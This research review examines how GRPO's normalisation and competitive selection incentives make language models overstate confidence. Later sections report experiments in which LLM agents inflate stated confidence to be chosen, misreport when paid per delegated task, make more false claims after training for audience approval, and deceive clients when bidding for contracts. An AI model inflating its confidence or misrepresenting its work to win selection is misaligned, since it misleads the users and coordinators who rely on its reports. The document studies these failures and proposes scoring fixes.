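Bereket and Leskovec tested the division by training models on the log score of their forecasts, which on its own rewards honesty. They first used 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden probability of "yes". The "model" was only a table of adjustable numbers that set how often it reported each probability from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category.

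In the second test, Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, predicted whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity in cells. The actual outcomes came from laboratory experiments.

| Training method | Calibration error, artificial data | Accuracy | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
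| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

RLOO compares each answer with the average of the others and does not divide.

On the artificial data, the model trained with standard GRPO learned to report 0.99 for every category with a true probability above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. If the true probabilities above one half are spread evenly, they average 0.75, so a report of 0.99 is too high by 0.24 on average.

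Accuracy barely changed because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. A developer who tracked accuracy alone would have missed the problem. The forecasts also became less useful for ranking, since a category with a 55% chance and one with a 95% chance both received 0.99.

The table of numbers became overconfident in the same way as the language model, even though the table had no beliefs to misreport and no intentions.

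The gene result may exaggerate the error a careful developer would see. For the other three methods, Bereket and Leskovec used the version of the model with the best reward on validation data. For standard GRPO, they wanted to see where it would settle, so they used a version from equally late in training, although its validation reward had started to fall early on. Stopping sooner would probably have produced a smaller error.

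### Why the division favours extreme reports

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and a model's four samples forecast 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Each forecast is rewarded using the Brier score. The table shows each forecast's reward minus the group's mean, followed by its average advantage with and without the division.

| Forecast | Above or below the mean if the event happens | If it does not | Average without the division | Average with the division |
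|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 0.9 | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

Without the division, the honest forecast of 0.7 has the highest average advantage. With it, 0.9 does best and 0.7 is slightly discouraged.

If the event happens, all four forecasts do fairly well, so their rewards are close together, with a standard deviation of 0.057. If it does not happen, they do badly by very different amounts, and the standard deviation is 0.168. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences relative to the large ones. This weakens the penalty for overconfidence, which normally comes from the large differences.

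In effect, the division weights each outcome by its probability divided by the spread of rewards when it occurs. As a simplified example, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and the spread is 1 if it happens and 2 if it doesn't. The weights are then 0.7/1 = 0.7 and 0.3/2 = 0.15, so training pushes the model towards reporting a probability of 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15), or about 0.82, instead of 0.7.

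Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove a general version for questions with any number of outcomes. Let q(k) be the probability of outcome k, let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the model's scores when k occurs, and let ε be the tiny constant in GRPO's denominator. The division moves the target from q(k) to a new probability proportional to

q(k) / (σ(k) + ε).

The target remains the honest forecast only if the scores have the same spread under every outcome. The proof assumes a very large group whose members all have the same evidence. It also holds the model's current mix of forecasts fixed, so it shows the direction of the next training step but not where training ends.

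A simple calculation suggests that forecasts on yes-or-no questions move all the way to the end of the scale. If the forecasts cluster tightly around r, their Brier or log scores spread about r/(1 − r) times as widely when the event doesn't happen as when it does. The new target's odds are therefore the true odds times the current forecasts' odds. With a true probability of 0.7, forecasts near 0.7 produce a target of about 0.845, and forecasts near 0.845 produce one of about 0.93. The target keeps moving ahead of the forecasts, which fits the reports of 0.99 on the artificial data. Bereket and Leskovec found the same feedback loop by estimating the advantages numerically.

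With only two samples, the division gives the better-scoring forecast +1 and the other −1, whatever the gap between their scores. This turns a proper score into a prize for the highest score, so training favours exaggeration for the same reason the one-event contest did, although no contestant is choosing a strategy here.

The target can be distorted in other ways when a question has three or more outcomes. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the scores are twice as spread out under the first outcome as under the other two. The target becomes 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which is flatter than the true distribution and makes the second outcome look the most likely. Ye and colleagues prove that the target becomes sharper if the scores are always less spread out under likelier outcomes, but that condition need not hold.

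The flaw is easier to miss in mathematics, where GRPO first became popular. Each problem has a fixed right answer, so the division changes how much a problem counts in training but not which answer does best. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise, but improved results when they were dense and noisy.

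### Forecasts of real events

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) noticed the problem in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* before Bereket and Leskovec explained it. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, using the Brier score and groups of four. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the figure was 7.9%.

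Some events are that unlikely, so these shares alone do not show which model was better calibrated. Stronger evidence comes from a later model that Turtel and colleagues trained on about 110,000 questions without the division. Its calibration error was 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the untrained model and 0.043 for Polymarket's prices. Removing the division also caused some answers in the smaller experiment to switch between English and Chinese or break into gibberish, and the larger run included penalties to discourage this.

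Ye and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with GLM-4.5-Air, which searched for news before each forecast. They trained it with the Brier score and separately with the log score, each with and without the division, and kept the other settings the same. The table shows the Brier loss, for which lower is better.

| Reward used in training | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
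| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model had a loss of 0.731, and assigning every option the same probability gave a loss of 0.771. Training with the division therefore made the model's forecasts worse than they were before training, and about as bad as assigning equal probabilities. The model still picked the right outcome about as often as the one trained without the division.

Under the Brier reward, the division also led to 121 unusable forecasts out of 3,188, compared with 3 without it. Each unusable forecast received the worst possible score, so Ye and colleagues also compared only the forecasts that were valid in both runs. The difference remained significant and came mainly from miscalibration. The forecasts had become too sharp, although the proof also allows other distortions.

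Several recent projects leave out the division. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on Brier scores, in groups of eight and without the division. The model's score on Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The post doesn't compare this with standard GRPO, so it doesn't show whether leaving out the division helped. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also omits the division, citing Bereket and Leskovec as the reason.

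Removing the division may not be enough to stop stated confidence from collapsing to 0 or 1. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents without it but adds a bonus proportional to c(1 − c), where c is the stated confidence, to prevent this collapse.

This bonus creates a new reason to misreport. If an agent receives a Brier score plus 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), where c is its reported confidence, and believes it has a 0.9 chance of success, it maximizes its expected reward by reporting about 0.79. The bonus prevents extreme reports by rewarding moderate ones, whether or not the agent believes them.

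A model can also become overconfident because its reward ignores confidence, as in the comparison by Damani and colleagues. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that training on correctness alone raised a model's calibration error on the GPQA science questions from 0.419 to 0.609. Removing the division would not help that model, so a developer who sees overconfidence needs to check the reward as well as the training method.

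### When one answer changes another's reward

Subtracting the mean is harmless in all of these experiments because each forecast's score depends only on that forecast and the outcome. Some newer rewards do not meet this condition. A developer who wants varied answers may give an answer a higher reward for differing from the others in its group, so changing one answer changes the rewards of the rest.

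Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what GRPO then rewards. In a group of K answers, let "own" be the reward an answer can expect for itself, and let "others" be the total that its groupmates can expect given that answer. Apart from the size of the steps, GRPO trains the model to maximise

own − others/(K − 1).

The group's total reward is an answer's own reward plus the rewards of the other answers in its group, so the answer's effect on those other rewards should have a weight of +1. GRPO gives it a weight of −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of answers in the group, which has the wrong sign.

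The proof uses the fact that subtracting the group's mean reward from an answer's reward is the same, up to a constant factor, as subtracting the average reward of the other K − 1 answers. Anything that raises the other answers' rewards therefore raises the standard the answer has to beat. If those rewards do not depend on the answer, as with ordinary individual scores, their average is a constant and has no effect on training.

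Suppose a group has four answers. A helpful answer would raise its own reward by 0.3 and the reward of each of the other three by 0.1, while a spiteful one would raise its own by 0.25 and lower each of the others' by 0.1.

| Answer | Change in the group's total | What GRPO credits |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +0.60 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Spiteful | −0.05 | 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35 |

GRPO favours the spiteful answer, even though that answer lowers the group's total reward. Gao and colleagues call this a zero-sum tournament because the groupmates' relative rewards always add up to zero. In the earlier example of a teammate who listens, the rival had the same incentive.

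With two samples, a bonus for being different disappears, because each answer's advantage is half the difference between the two rewards and a bonus that both receive cancels out. In larger groups of K samples, GRPO keeps (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of the bonus's proper weight. That fraction is one third for four samples and three sevenths for eight, and it stays below one half for any group size.

### Matching a range of opinions

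Gao and colleagues tested the theory on GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey questions and the answers people gave in many countries. They asked the model Qwen3.5-9B to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country. They wanted repeated samples to match the survey, so if 60% of respondents chose one option and 40% another, the model should give those answers in the same proportions.

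The reward for an answer was twice its share in the survey, minus the fraction of other samples in its group that gave the same answer. This penalty discourages the model from always giving the most popular answer. With only two samples, however, both answers always receive the same penalty, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. Only the survey share then affects training, so the model should learn to give the most popular answer every time.

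For a survey split 60 to 40, the formulas predict these results.

| Training method | How often the model gives the majority answer |
|---|---|
| GRPO, 2 samples | 100% |
| GRPO, 4 samples | 80% |
| GRPO, 8 samples | 73% |
| Each answer's own reward, with no group mean | 70% |
| Maximising the group's total reward | 60% |

Larger groups help, but as they grow GRPO approaches only the fourth row. It never reaches the survey's proportions.

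To reach the last row, Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO. An answer's advantage is

R(whole group) − K/(K − 1) × R(group without this answer),

where R is the total reward. This is a form of difference reward. The first term counts the answer's full effect on its groupmates, and the second only reduces noise. A group of two leaves only one answer after the removal, with nothing to compare it with, so the method replaces the second term with an estimate.

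After 200 training steps, Gao and colleagues measured the squared error between the model's answers and the survey results on 510 new questions. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

| Samples per question | GRPO | Team-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.491 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.181 | 0.074 |
| 8 | 0.179 | 0.077 |

With two samples, GRPO more than doubled the error. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the model's answers agreed. Training on each answer's own reward, without subtracting the group mean, gave a lower error of 0.131.

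These runs did not divide by the standard deviation. When Gao and colleagues added the division, the error with two samples stayed about the same, at 0.508. The tournament is therefore a separate problem from the overconfidence that Bereket and Leskovec found, and removing the division does not fix it.

The results match the predictions closely, so a failure to learn probably doesn't explain them. However, they cover only the mix of answers a model gives, not the probabilities it states. Someone who sampled the GRPO model would wrongly conclude that nearly everyone in a country agreed, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model would also have misstated the percentages if asked.

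### Varied answers and shared rewards

A second experiment used open-ended requests and multiplied each answer's quality by a bonus for differing from the other answers in its group. The untrained model averaged 4.33 distinct answers in ten samples. With two samples per prompt in training, GRPO lowered this to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56. When asked to pick a random prime number below 50, the GRPO model chose 23 in seven of ten samples.

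Raising the weight on diversity made the GRPO model less diverse. The distance between its two answers is the same for both, so the bonus only multiplies the difference in their quality, and a larger bonus trains the model more strongly toward quality. GRPO produced better single answers, with an average quality of 9.04 compared with 8.51 for Team-GRPO, so a user who reads only one answer might prefer the GRPO model.

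A developer can sometimes fix GRPO by increasing the bonus. If the bonus adds the same amount to both answers in a pair, multiplying it by 3 for groups of four, or by 7/3 for groups of eight, restores its proper weight. No multiplier works for groups of two, because the bonus cancels out regardless of its size. A larger bonus also cannot fully repair the reward in this experiment, because an answer's quality affects how much it gains from being different.

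Subtracting the mean affects other ways of paying a group differently.

| Reward for each sampled answer | Effect of subtracting the group's mean |
|---|---|
| Its own score | Only the size of the steps changes |
| The group's total or best score, paid to every answer | All rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero |
| The share of groupmates it beats | The reward becomes slightly stronger |

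The second row implies that a model would learn nothing from a team-total reward applied within a single GRPO group. A developer training several agents together can avoid this by running the whole team several times and comparing each run's total with the totals from the other runs. Gao and colleagues note that an existing multi-agent version of GRPO works this way. One run's answers cannot affect another run's reward, so subtracting the mean adds no rivalry between teammates, though any existing reason to misreport remains.

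Some methods have no answer key and reward an answer for matching the majority of the group. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) shows that in such self-rewarding methods the same answer can earn quite different rewards depending on the model's other samples. According to Gao and colleagues, subtracting the mean from a majority reward changes only the size of the steps, so it does not set the answers against each other. But as in peer prediction, answers that share a mistake can still earn the reward.

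## Experiments in which an agent's stated confidence decides whether it is chosen

Zhou and colleagues tested whether language-model agents on a team inflate their stated confidence when a coordinator tells them it will use only the most confident agents, and whether a different reward stops them. These agents can react to the competition, unlike the answers in a GRPO group, which compete only through the training formula.

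### Why the Brier score fails at a cutoff

In the main experiment, six agents searched the web to answer 200 queries. Two ran on Qwen3-8B, two on Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent proposed some material and stated the probability that it was relevant, and the coordinator forwarded the proposals of the two agents that stated the highest probabilities. The proposals were final before the agents stated these probabilities, so an agent could change only the probability it reported.

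Suppose an agent receives a benefit b if the coordinator chooses it, plus η times its Brier score. It believes its proposal is relevant with probability q, which is just too low to win a place, but it would win one by reporting q + d. This misreport lowers its expected Brier score by d², so it pays whenever

b > ηd².

With a score weight η of 1, an agent whose belief is 0.1 below the cutoff loses about 0.01 by reporting a confidence just above it, so the agent gains by doing this whenever the benefit of being chosen exceeds 0.01. A larger weight deters some agents but never all of them. If the benefit is 1, deterring this agent takes a weight of 100, and deterring one whose belief is 0.01 below the cutoff takes a weight of 10,000.

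In these experiments, the coordinator chooses agents before anyone checks their proposals, so an agent that reports high confidence is chosen even if its proposal is worthless. In a single-prize forecasting contest, by contrast, an exaggerated forecast wins only if the event goes the way the forecaster predicted.

The experiment set both the benefit of being selected and the score weight to 1. Since no report can move by more than 1, almost every agent below the cutoff gained by inflating its report. An agent that believed 5% could claim 95%, lose 0.81 on its Brier score and still have a net gain. The test therefore shows what models do when selection is worth much more than accuracy, not when the two are closely balanced.

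### What the models did unaided

Zhou and colleagues showed each model its proposal, the evidence for it and the confidence it had originally stated, then asked for a final confidence. One version of the prompt only repeated the question. The others described a benefit for being selected, and some also described the Brier score. Each version produced 1,200 reports.

| Reward described in the prompt | Change in confidence from the neutral repeat | Average distance from original confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
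|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral repeat) | 0 | 0.185 | 0.0% |
| Selection | +0.218 | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Selection and Brier score | +0.070 | 0.225 | 51.6% |

Eligible agents are those whose original confidence was below the cutoff. The paper doesn't say how many there were. The coordinator chooses only two agents per query, so the eligible agents can't all have been chosen. Crossing therefore presumably means passing the cutoff set by the other agents' original reports.

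The neutral repeat is an important control because asking again moved reports by 0.185 on average. No eligible agent crossed the cutoff in that condition, which is odd given how far reports moved. Zhou and colleagues may have counted crossings relative to the neutral reports, which would make the figure zero by definition. The rise of 0.218 (95% confidence interval 0.196 to 0.249) doesn't depend on how they counted crossings.

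The Brier score reduced inflation even though inflating still had a higher expected payoff. The models may have favored accuracy more than the payoffs justified, or may not have worked out that a large exaggeration would raise their expected payoff. A later test supports the second explanation. When models could consult a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report, crossings under the same reward rose from 51.6% to 75.3%. The test's prompt also listed the competing reports, which may account for some of the increase.

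### Overconfidence without a reward for being chosen

A coordinator that trusts stated confidence can choose badly even if agents gain nothing from being chosen. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents that solved problems together, with the most confident agent speaking next. On 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems, agents running on gpt-oss-120b stated an average confidence of 79% but were right 52% of the time. Picking the most confident agent gave a right answer 49.7% of the time, barely better than the 49.0% from picking at random. With a Gemma model, picking the most confident agent did worse than picking at random, by 5.6 percentage points on one set of problems and 11.2 on another.

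Jiang and colleagues largely corrected the overconfidence by mapping each stated confidence to the accuracy usually observed at that level, which cut the calibration error from 0.278 to 0.008. But this kind of correction never reverses the order of two reports, so it can't help a coordinator whose most confident agent is the wrong one to pick. It can help when agents exaggerate by different amounts. *Agora* (2026) describes an auction that allocates tasks by confidence. The auction lowered accuracy on four of five benchmarks without calibration, by up to 4.0 points, but raised it on all five with calibration, by 0.2 to 8.7 points.

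Arghal and colleagues separated ordinary overconfidence from the effect of incentives by asking the same model for its confidence outside and inside a delegation game. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.096 when they asked directly and by 0.192 when the model earned a fee for each task the user delegated. The reports also became less informative. The model's average confidence was 0.285 higher for right answers than for wrong ones outside the game, but 0.139 higher inside it. A user could not recover the lost information by subtracting a fixed amount from every report.

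The risk of losing future work didn't keep the model honest. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-round version of their game. If the user believed that every high report was honest, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so an agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation.

*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) uses a simulation to show how much harm inflated claims can do. With ten agents, three of which exaggerated their quality, choosing the agent with the highest claim gave an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random. Choosing by claims was worse than choosing at random in only 10 of the 36 configurations tested, mainly those where many agents exaggerated a lot. Prakash set the exaggerations by hand, so the simulation doesn't show that models would exaggerate.

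### Cancelling the benefit of selection

One fix is to deduct from an agent's payment whatever it gains from being chosen. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) describes a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about rain before choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster gets a small kickback if the mayor rents the hall. If the mayor deducts the kickback's value from the forecaster's payment whenever she chooses the hall, the forecaster no longer gains by exaggerating the chance of rain.

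For an agent that wants to be chosen, the total becomes

benefit of selection − the same amount + η × Brier score.

The first two terms cancel, leaving only the Brier score, so an honest report is again best. Zhou and colleagues call this Compensated Proper Scoring. Boutilier proves that, when the decision maker knows the expert's benefit, every payment that makes honesty best has this form, a proper score minus that benefit. The expert doesn't need to know in advance how the decision maker will choose, only that she will deduct the benefit.

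An expert may still refuse to take part. In the experiment's units, an agent with a belief of 0.8 that is chosen expects 0.84 from its Brier score but gives up a benefit of 1. If it expected to be chosen without reporting anything, it would rather stay silent and keep the benefit. The organiser can prevent this by adding a large enough constant to the score, but then has to give larger rewards.

### Charging for displaced agents

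Zhou and colleagues' own proposal, the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism, keeps the deduction and the Brier score and adds two terms.

| Term in the payment | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Minus the benefit of selection | Removes the reward for being chosen |
| Plus the value of the place, if the agent wins it and its proposal proves relevant | Makes a place worth having only for a good proposal |
| Minus the value that the other agents lose, judged by their reports | Charges the agent for displacing others |
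| Plus η × Brier score | Makes honesty better than any other report that leads to the same selection |

Suppose each of the two places is worth one point. The two highest reports from other agents are 0.9 and 0.6, and an agent whose actual confidence is 0.5 reports 0.7. It displaces the agent that reported 0.6, so it has 0.6 points deducted. It expects only 0.5 points from its own proposal, so it loses 0.1 on average, plus 0.04 on its Brier score. Under compensated scoring it would lose only the 0.04.

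The added terms form a Groves scheme. By themselves, they would ensure that no report earned an agent more than an honest one, but other reports could earn just as much. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, an agent whose belief was 0.165 would have earned the same for any report from 0.01 to 0.36.

Honest reporting is the single best choice under both repairs, so the extra charge matters only if agents make mistakes or the coordinator deducts the wrong amount. The table shows how much an agent loses by reporting just enough confidence to cross the cutoff, when a place is worth one point and the score weight is 1.

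| Belief's distance below the cutoff | Loss under compensated scoring | Loss under pivot scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

Both repairs require checking whether proposals were relevant, which can take a lot of work. The coordinator therefore audits each proposal with a fixed probability, 30% by default, and divides the score by that probability so that the average is the same as if every proposal were audited. It has to audit rejected proposals as well as chosen ones. Otherwise an agent's report would affect whether the agent gets a score, which could create another reason to misreport.

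### Results with a payoff table

Zhou and colleagues tested both repairs with the payoff tool. The tool didn't mark the best report, and the model made the final choice.

| | Brier score only | Compensated scoring | Pivot scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from original confidence | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Queries with the same two agents chosen, in the same order, as under the original reports | 0.0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
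| Reports with the highest listed payoff | 78.3% | 93.7% | 86.7% |
| Brier loss (lower is better) | 0.729 | 0.412 | 0.403 |

Both repairs removed nearly all the distortion. The simpler one kept reports closer to the original confidence and reproduced the original selection more often, by a statistically significant 7 percentage points. Pivot scoring led to fewer crossings and a slightly lower Brier loss.

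The original reports had a Brier loss of 0.414, so a perfectly honest agent would have scored the same. Pivot scoring had a lower loss only because some reports differed from the original confidence in a direction that happened to be more accurate, so the lower loss isn't evidence of greater honesty.

The test is also easier than it looks, because the tool calculated the payoffs using the original confidence as the agent's belief. Under either repair, reporting that confidence therefore had the highest payoff in the table, and a model could appear honest by picking the largest number. The results show that models can follow a payoff table, but neither repair was tested without the table. A model that only read a description of the pivot charge might not see that honesty was its best choice.

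### Replacing the model with an optimiser

The strongest results for pivot scoring come from replays in which a program chose the reports. When the program calculated payoffs exactly, both repairs perfectly reproduced the original reports and selections, which is consistent with the proofs.

Zhou and colleagues then added random errors to the calculated payoffs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The errors changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under compensated scoring and 11.2% under pivot scoring. Increasing the weight on the Brier score to match the overall range of payoffs reduced the rate for compensated scoring only to 17.2%. Compensated scoring roughly matched pivot scoring when the weight was 8, but the Brier payments were then eight times as large. This is good evidence that the displacement charge protects against calculation errors, although a language model's mistakes may not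 resemble random noise.

The replays also covered 50 database faults, in which six specialist agents competed for two places. Difference rewards raised the diagnosis success rate from 62.7% under the Brier score alone to 82.7%, but left the reports about as far from the original beliefs (0.344 compared with 0.339). Pivot scoring raised the success rate to 90.7% and removed the distortion. The two methods again performed equally well when the program calculated payoffs exactly.

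### Are the original reports a good standard of honesty?

Zhou and colleagues treat a model's original confidence as its belief, though they acknowledge that it is a proxy. It is only an earlier statement by the same model, and it is unstable, since it changed in the neutral repeat.

The original reports were also badly calibrated. Their Brier loss was 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 that always reporting 50% would have given. But the reports were still useful for ranking proposals. In the replay, selecting agents by their original confidence gave a search quality of 0.453 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.328 when the program optimised reports for selection and the Brier score.

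When the agents first discussed and revised their confidence, their calibration improved (Brier loss fell to 0.198), but selection got worse (search quality fell to 0.364). Pivot scoring preserved the revised reports exactly, so it also preserved the worse selection. The usefulness of an honest report depends on the belief behind it, and one way to improve that belief is to give a model its track record. *MarketBench* (2026) found that models were poor at predicting their own success on 93 software tasks, but that a short summary of their results on other tasks made the predictions more useful.

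Scoring also works only if the agent keeps the proposal it rated. In the mathematics discussions that Jiang and colleagues studied, in 20.4% of cases the chosen agent publicly gave a different answer from the one it had rated. For either repair to work there, a coordinator would have to score the answer it uses or forbid changes.

### Wrong deductions, rare audits and collusion

The coordinator has to know exactly how much an agent values being chosen. If the benefit is 1 and the coordinator deducts only 0.95, an agent below the cutoff gains by overstating its confidence to cross it, provided its true confidence is within about 0.22 of the cutoff under compensated scoring, or about 0.05 under pivot scoring. If the coordinator deducts too much, an agent just above the cutoff can gain by understating its confidence to avoid being chosen. In the replay, a 5% error in the deduction reduced the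 share of queries with the original selection from 100% to 46.5% under pivot scoring and to about 15% under compensated scoring.

Boutilier argues that such errors do limited harm, because profitable misreports occur when the decision maker is almost indifferent between her options. If two agents have nearly equal chances of being right, choosing the worse one only slightly lowers the chance of a right answer. This argument works only for small errors. It doesn't cover an agent that values being chosen for reasons the coordinator can't see, such as training that rewarded it for winning users' attention.

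Rare audits make payments erratic. If the coordinator audits 10% of proposals, an audited agent receives ten times the usual payment for its results and the others receive nothing for theirs. At that audit rate, the variance of payments was 15.4 times its level under full auditing in the search task and 30.1 times in the database task. The coordinator audited nobody in more than half the rounds.

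This doesn't matter to an agent that cares only about its average payment, which is what the proofs assume. But *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes that a rule that is proper for such an agent may not be proper for a risk-averse one. Under the Brier score, a risk-averse agent can make its payment more predictable by reporting closer to 50%.

The proofs also don't cover collusion. In the earlier example of two places worth one point each, suppose three agents believe 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. If they report honestly, each of the two winners is charged 0.6. If the loser reports 0.3 instead, both charges fall to 0.3. The loser gives up 0.09 on its Brier score, and the winners save 0.6 between them, so all three can gain if they share the savings.

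No independent replication appears to have come out by early December 2026. The most useful replication would test both repairs without the payoff tool and vary how much an agent gains from being chosen, instead of fixing that gain at a level where almost any lie benefits the agent.

### Raising the bar instead

A coordinator that can't deduct the benefit of approval may be able to raise the cutoff to allow for exaggeration. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies a single agent that receives a proper score and also wants approval to act. Suppose the coordinator wants to approve the agent only if its chance of success is at least 0.4. If the agent's Brier score has a weight of 1 and approval is worth 0.09 to it, the agent will exaggerate by up to 0.3 to win approval, because exaggerating by 0.3 lowers its expected score by 0.3² = 0.09. The coordinator should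 therefore require a report of at least 0.7.

An agent that believes the probability is 0.5 reports 0.7 and gets approval. One that believes it is 0.3 would have to exaggerate by 0.4 to get approval, so it prefers to report honestly. The coordinator approves exactly the agents it wants to, even though some of them lie. But agents that believe 0.45 and 0.65 both report 0.7, so the coordinator can't tell them apart, and the method is no use to someone who needs the probability itself.

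The method also fails if approval is worth too much. With the benefit of 1 and score weight of 1 used in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, any agent with a belief above zero would gain by claiming 100%, so no bar would be high enough. Lovén and Tarkoma prove their result for one agent facing a fixed bar, but when a coordinator picks the top two of six, the bar depends on the reports of the other agents, who have the same reason to exaggerate.

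## Experiments with language-model agents that compete or share a payoff

An agent that wants to be chosen can overstate a probability, but it can also describe its work falsely, withhold a useful fact, break a promise or disparage a rival. Researchers have tested language models for all of these behaviors, and a high rate of one is little evidence about the rates of the others. A false report contradicts something the agent knows, but an agent can withhold a fact without saying anything false, and a broken promise concerns what the agent will do rather than what it believes.

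Most of these experiments only describe a payoff in the prompt, such as one agent winning a contract or the loser having to leave. The model receives nothing, whatever the outcome. If it lies more, it may be reasoning that lying would increase its payoff, or it may be imitating a ruthless competitor.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win an audience's approval. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories, with prompts that told them to stay truthful. They wrote two messages for each item, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, said which they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the message that most of the audience chose and discarded the other, regardless of the margin. A second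 method, text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's thoughts about both messages.

GPT-4o then checked new messages against the product description, biography or article. The table shows the results for text feedback, with the second column giving how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | False claims before training | False claims after |
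|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, but often from a low level. Qwen's figures for sales correspond to an increase from about 9 false pitches in 1,024 to 13. GPT-4o checked each set three times and found 7 to 11 false pitches before training and 10 to 15 after, so its counts varied between checks by about as much as they rose after training.

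Winning and misrepresentation did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate without winning noticeably more often, while Llama's social media posts won more often and became more accurate. The abstract makes the link look stronger than it is. It pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods, and its paired election figures come from different models.

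The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misrepresentation in sales again rose, by 18% on average, but false claims in campaign statements did not change on average.

Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the training made the model more persuasive, but the false claims may not have been what persuaded people. One pitch called a watch case silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. One post reported 80 deaths where the article reported at least 78, which looks more like careless rounding than an attempt to get attention. El and Zou compared the trained models with the untrained ones and with each other, but not with models trained on randomly chosen messages. That comparison would show how much of the change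 comes from selecting winners and how much from training a model on its own writing.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) have two agents bid against each other for a contract and give them private facts, which makes false reports easier to identify. In one of the 50 scenarios, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges $6,500, so neither can honestly offer what the client wants. GPT-4o plays both the client, who sees only what the bidders say, and an auditor, who compares their statements with the private facts.

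The default prompt told bidders to emphasise their strengths and did not mention deception. When each bidder made a single proposal, the auditor found at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions, depending on the model, but in only 36% to 64% of turns. By the paper's definitions, these two measures should be equal when a bidder speaks once, so the true rate is uncertain, though even 36% is high.

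After a five-round session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once, with no change to its weights. With deception still unmentioned, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained falsehoods rose from 64% to 78%. Qwen's win rate rose from 8% to 44%, and the share of its turns that contained falsehoods rose from 52% to 68%.

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception helps bidders win, but the starting win rates, from the single-proposal sessions, are hard to interpret. The client's instructions require it to pick a winner every time, so the average win rates of first and second bidders should add up to 100%, but they were about 6% and 2%. Without a sensible baseline, the increase in win rates can't show how much the extra falsehoods helped.

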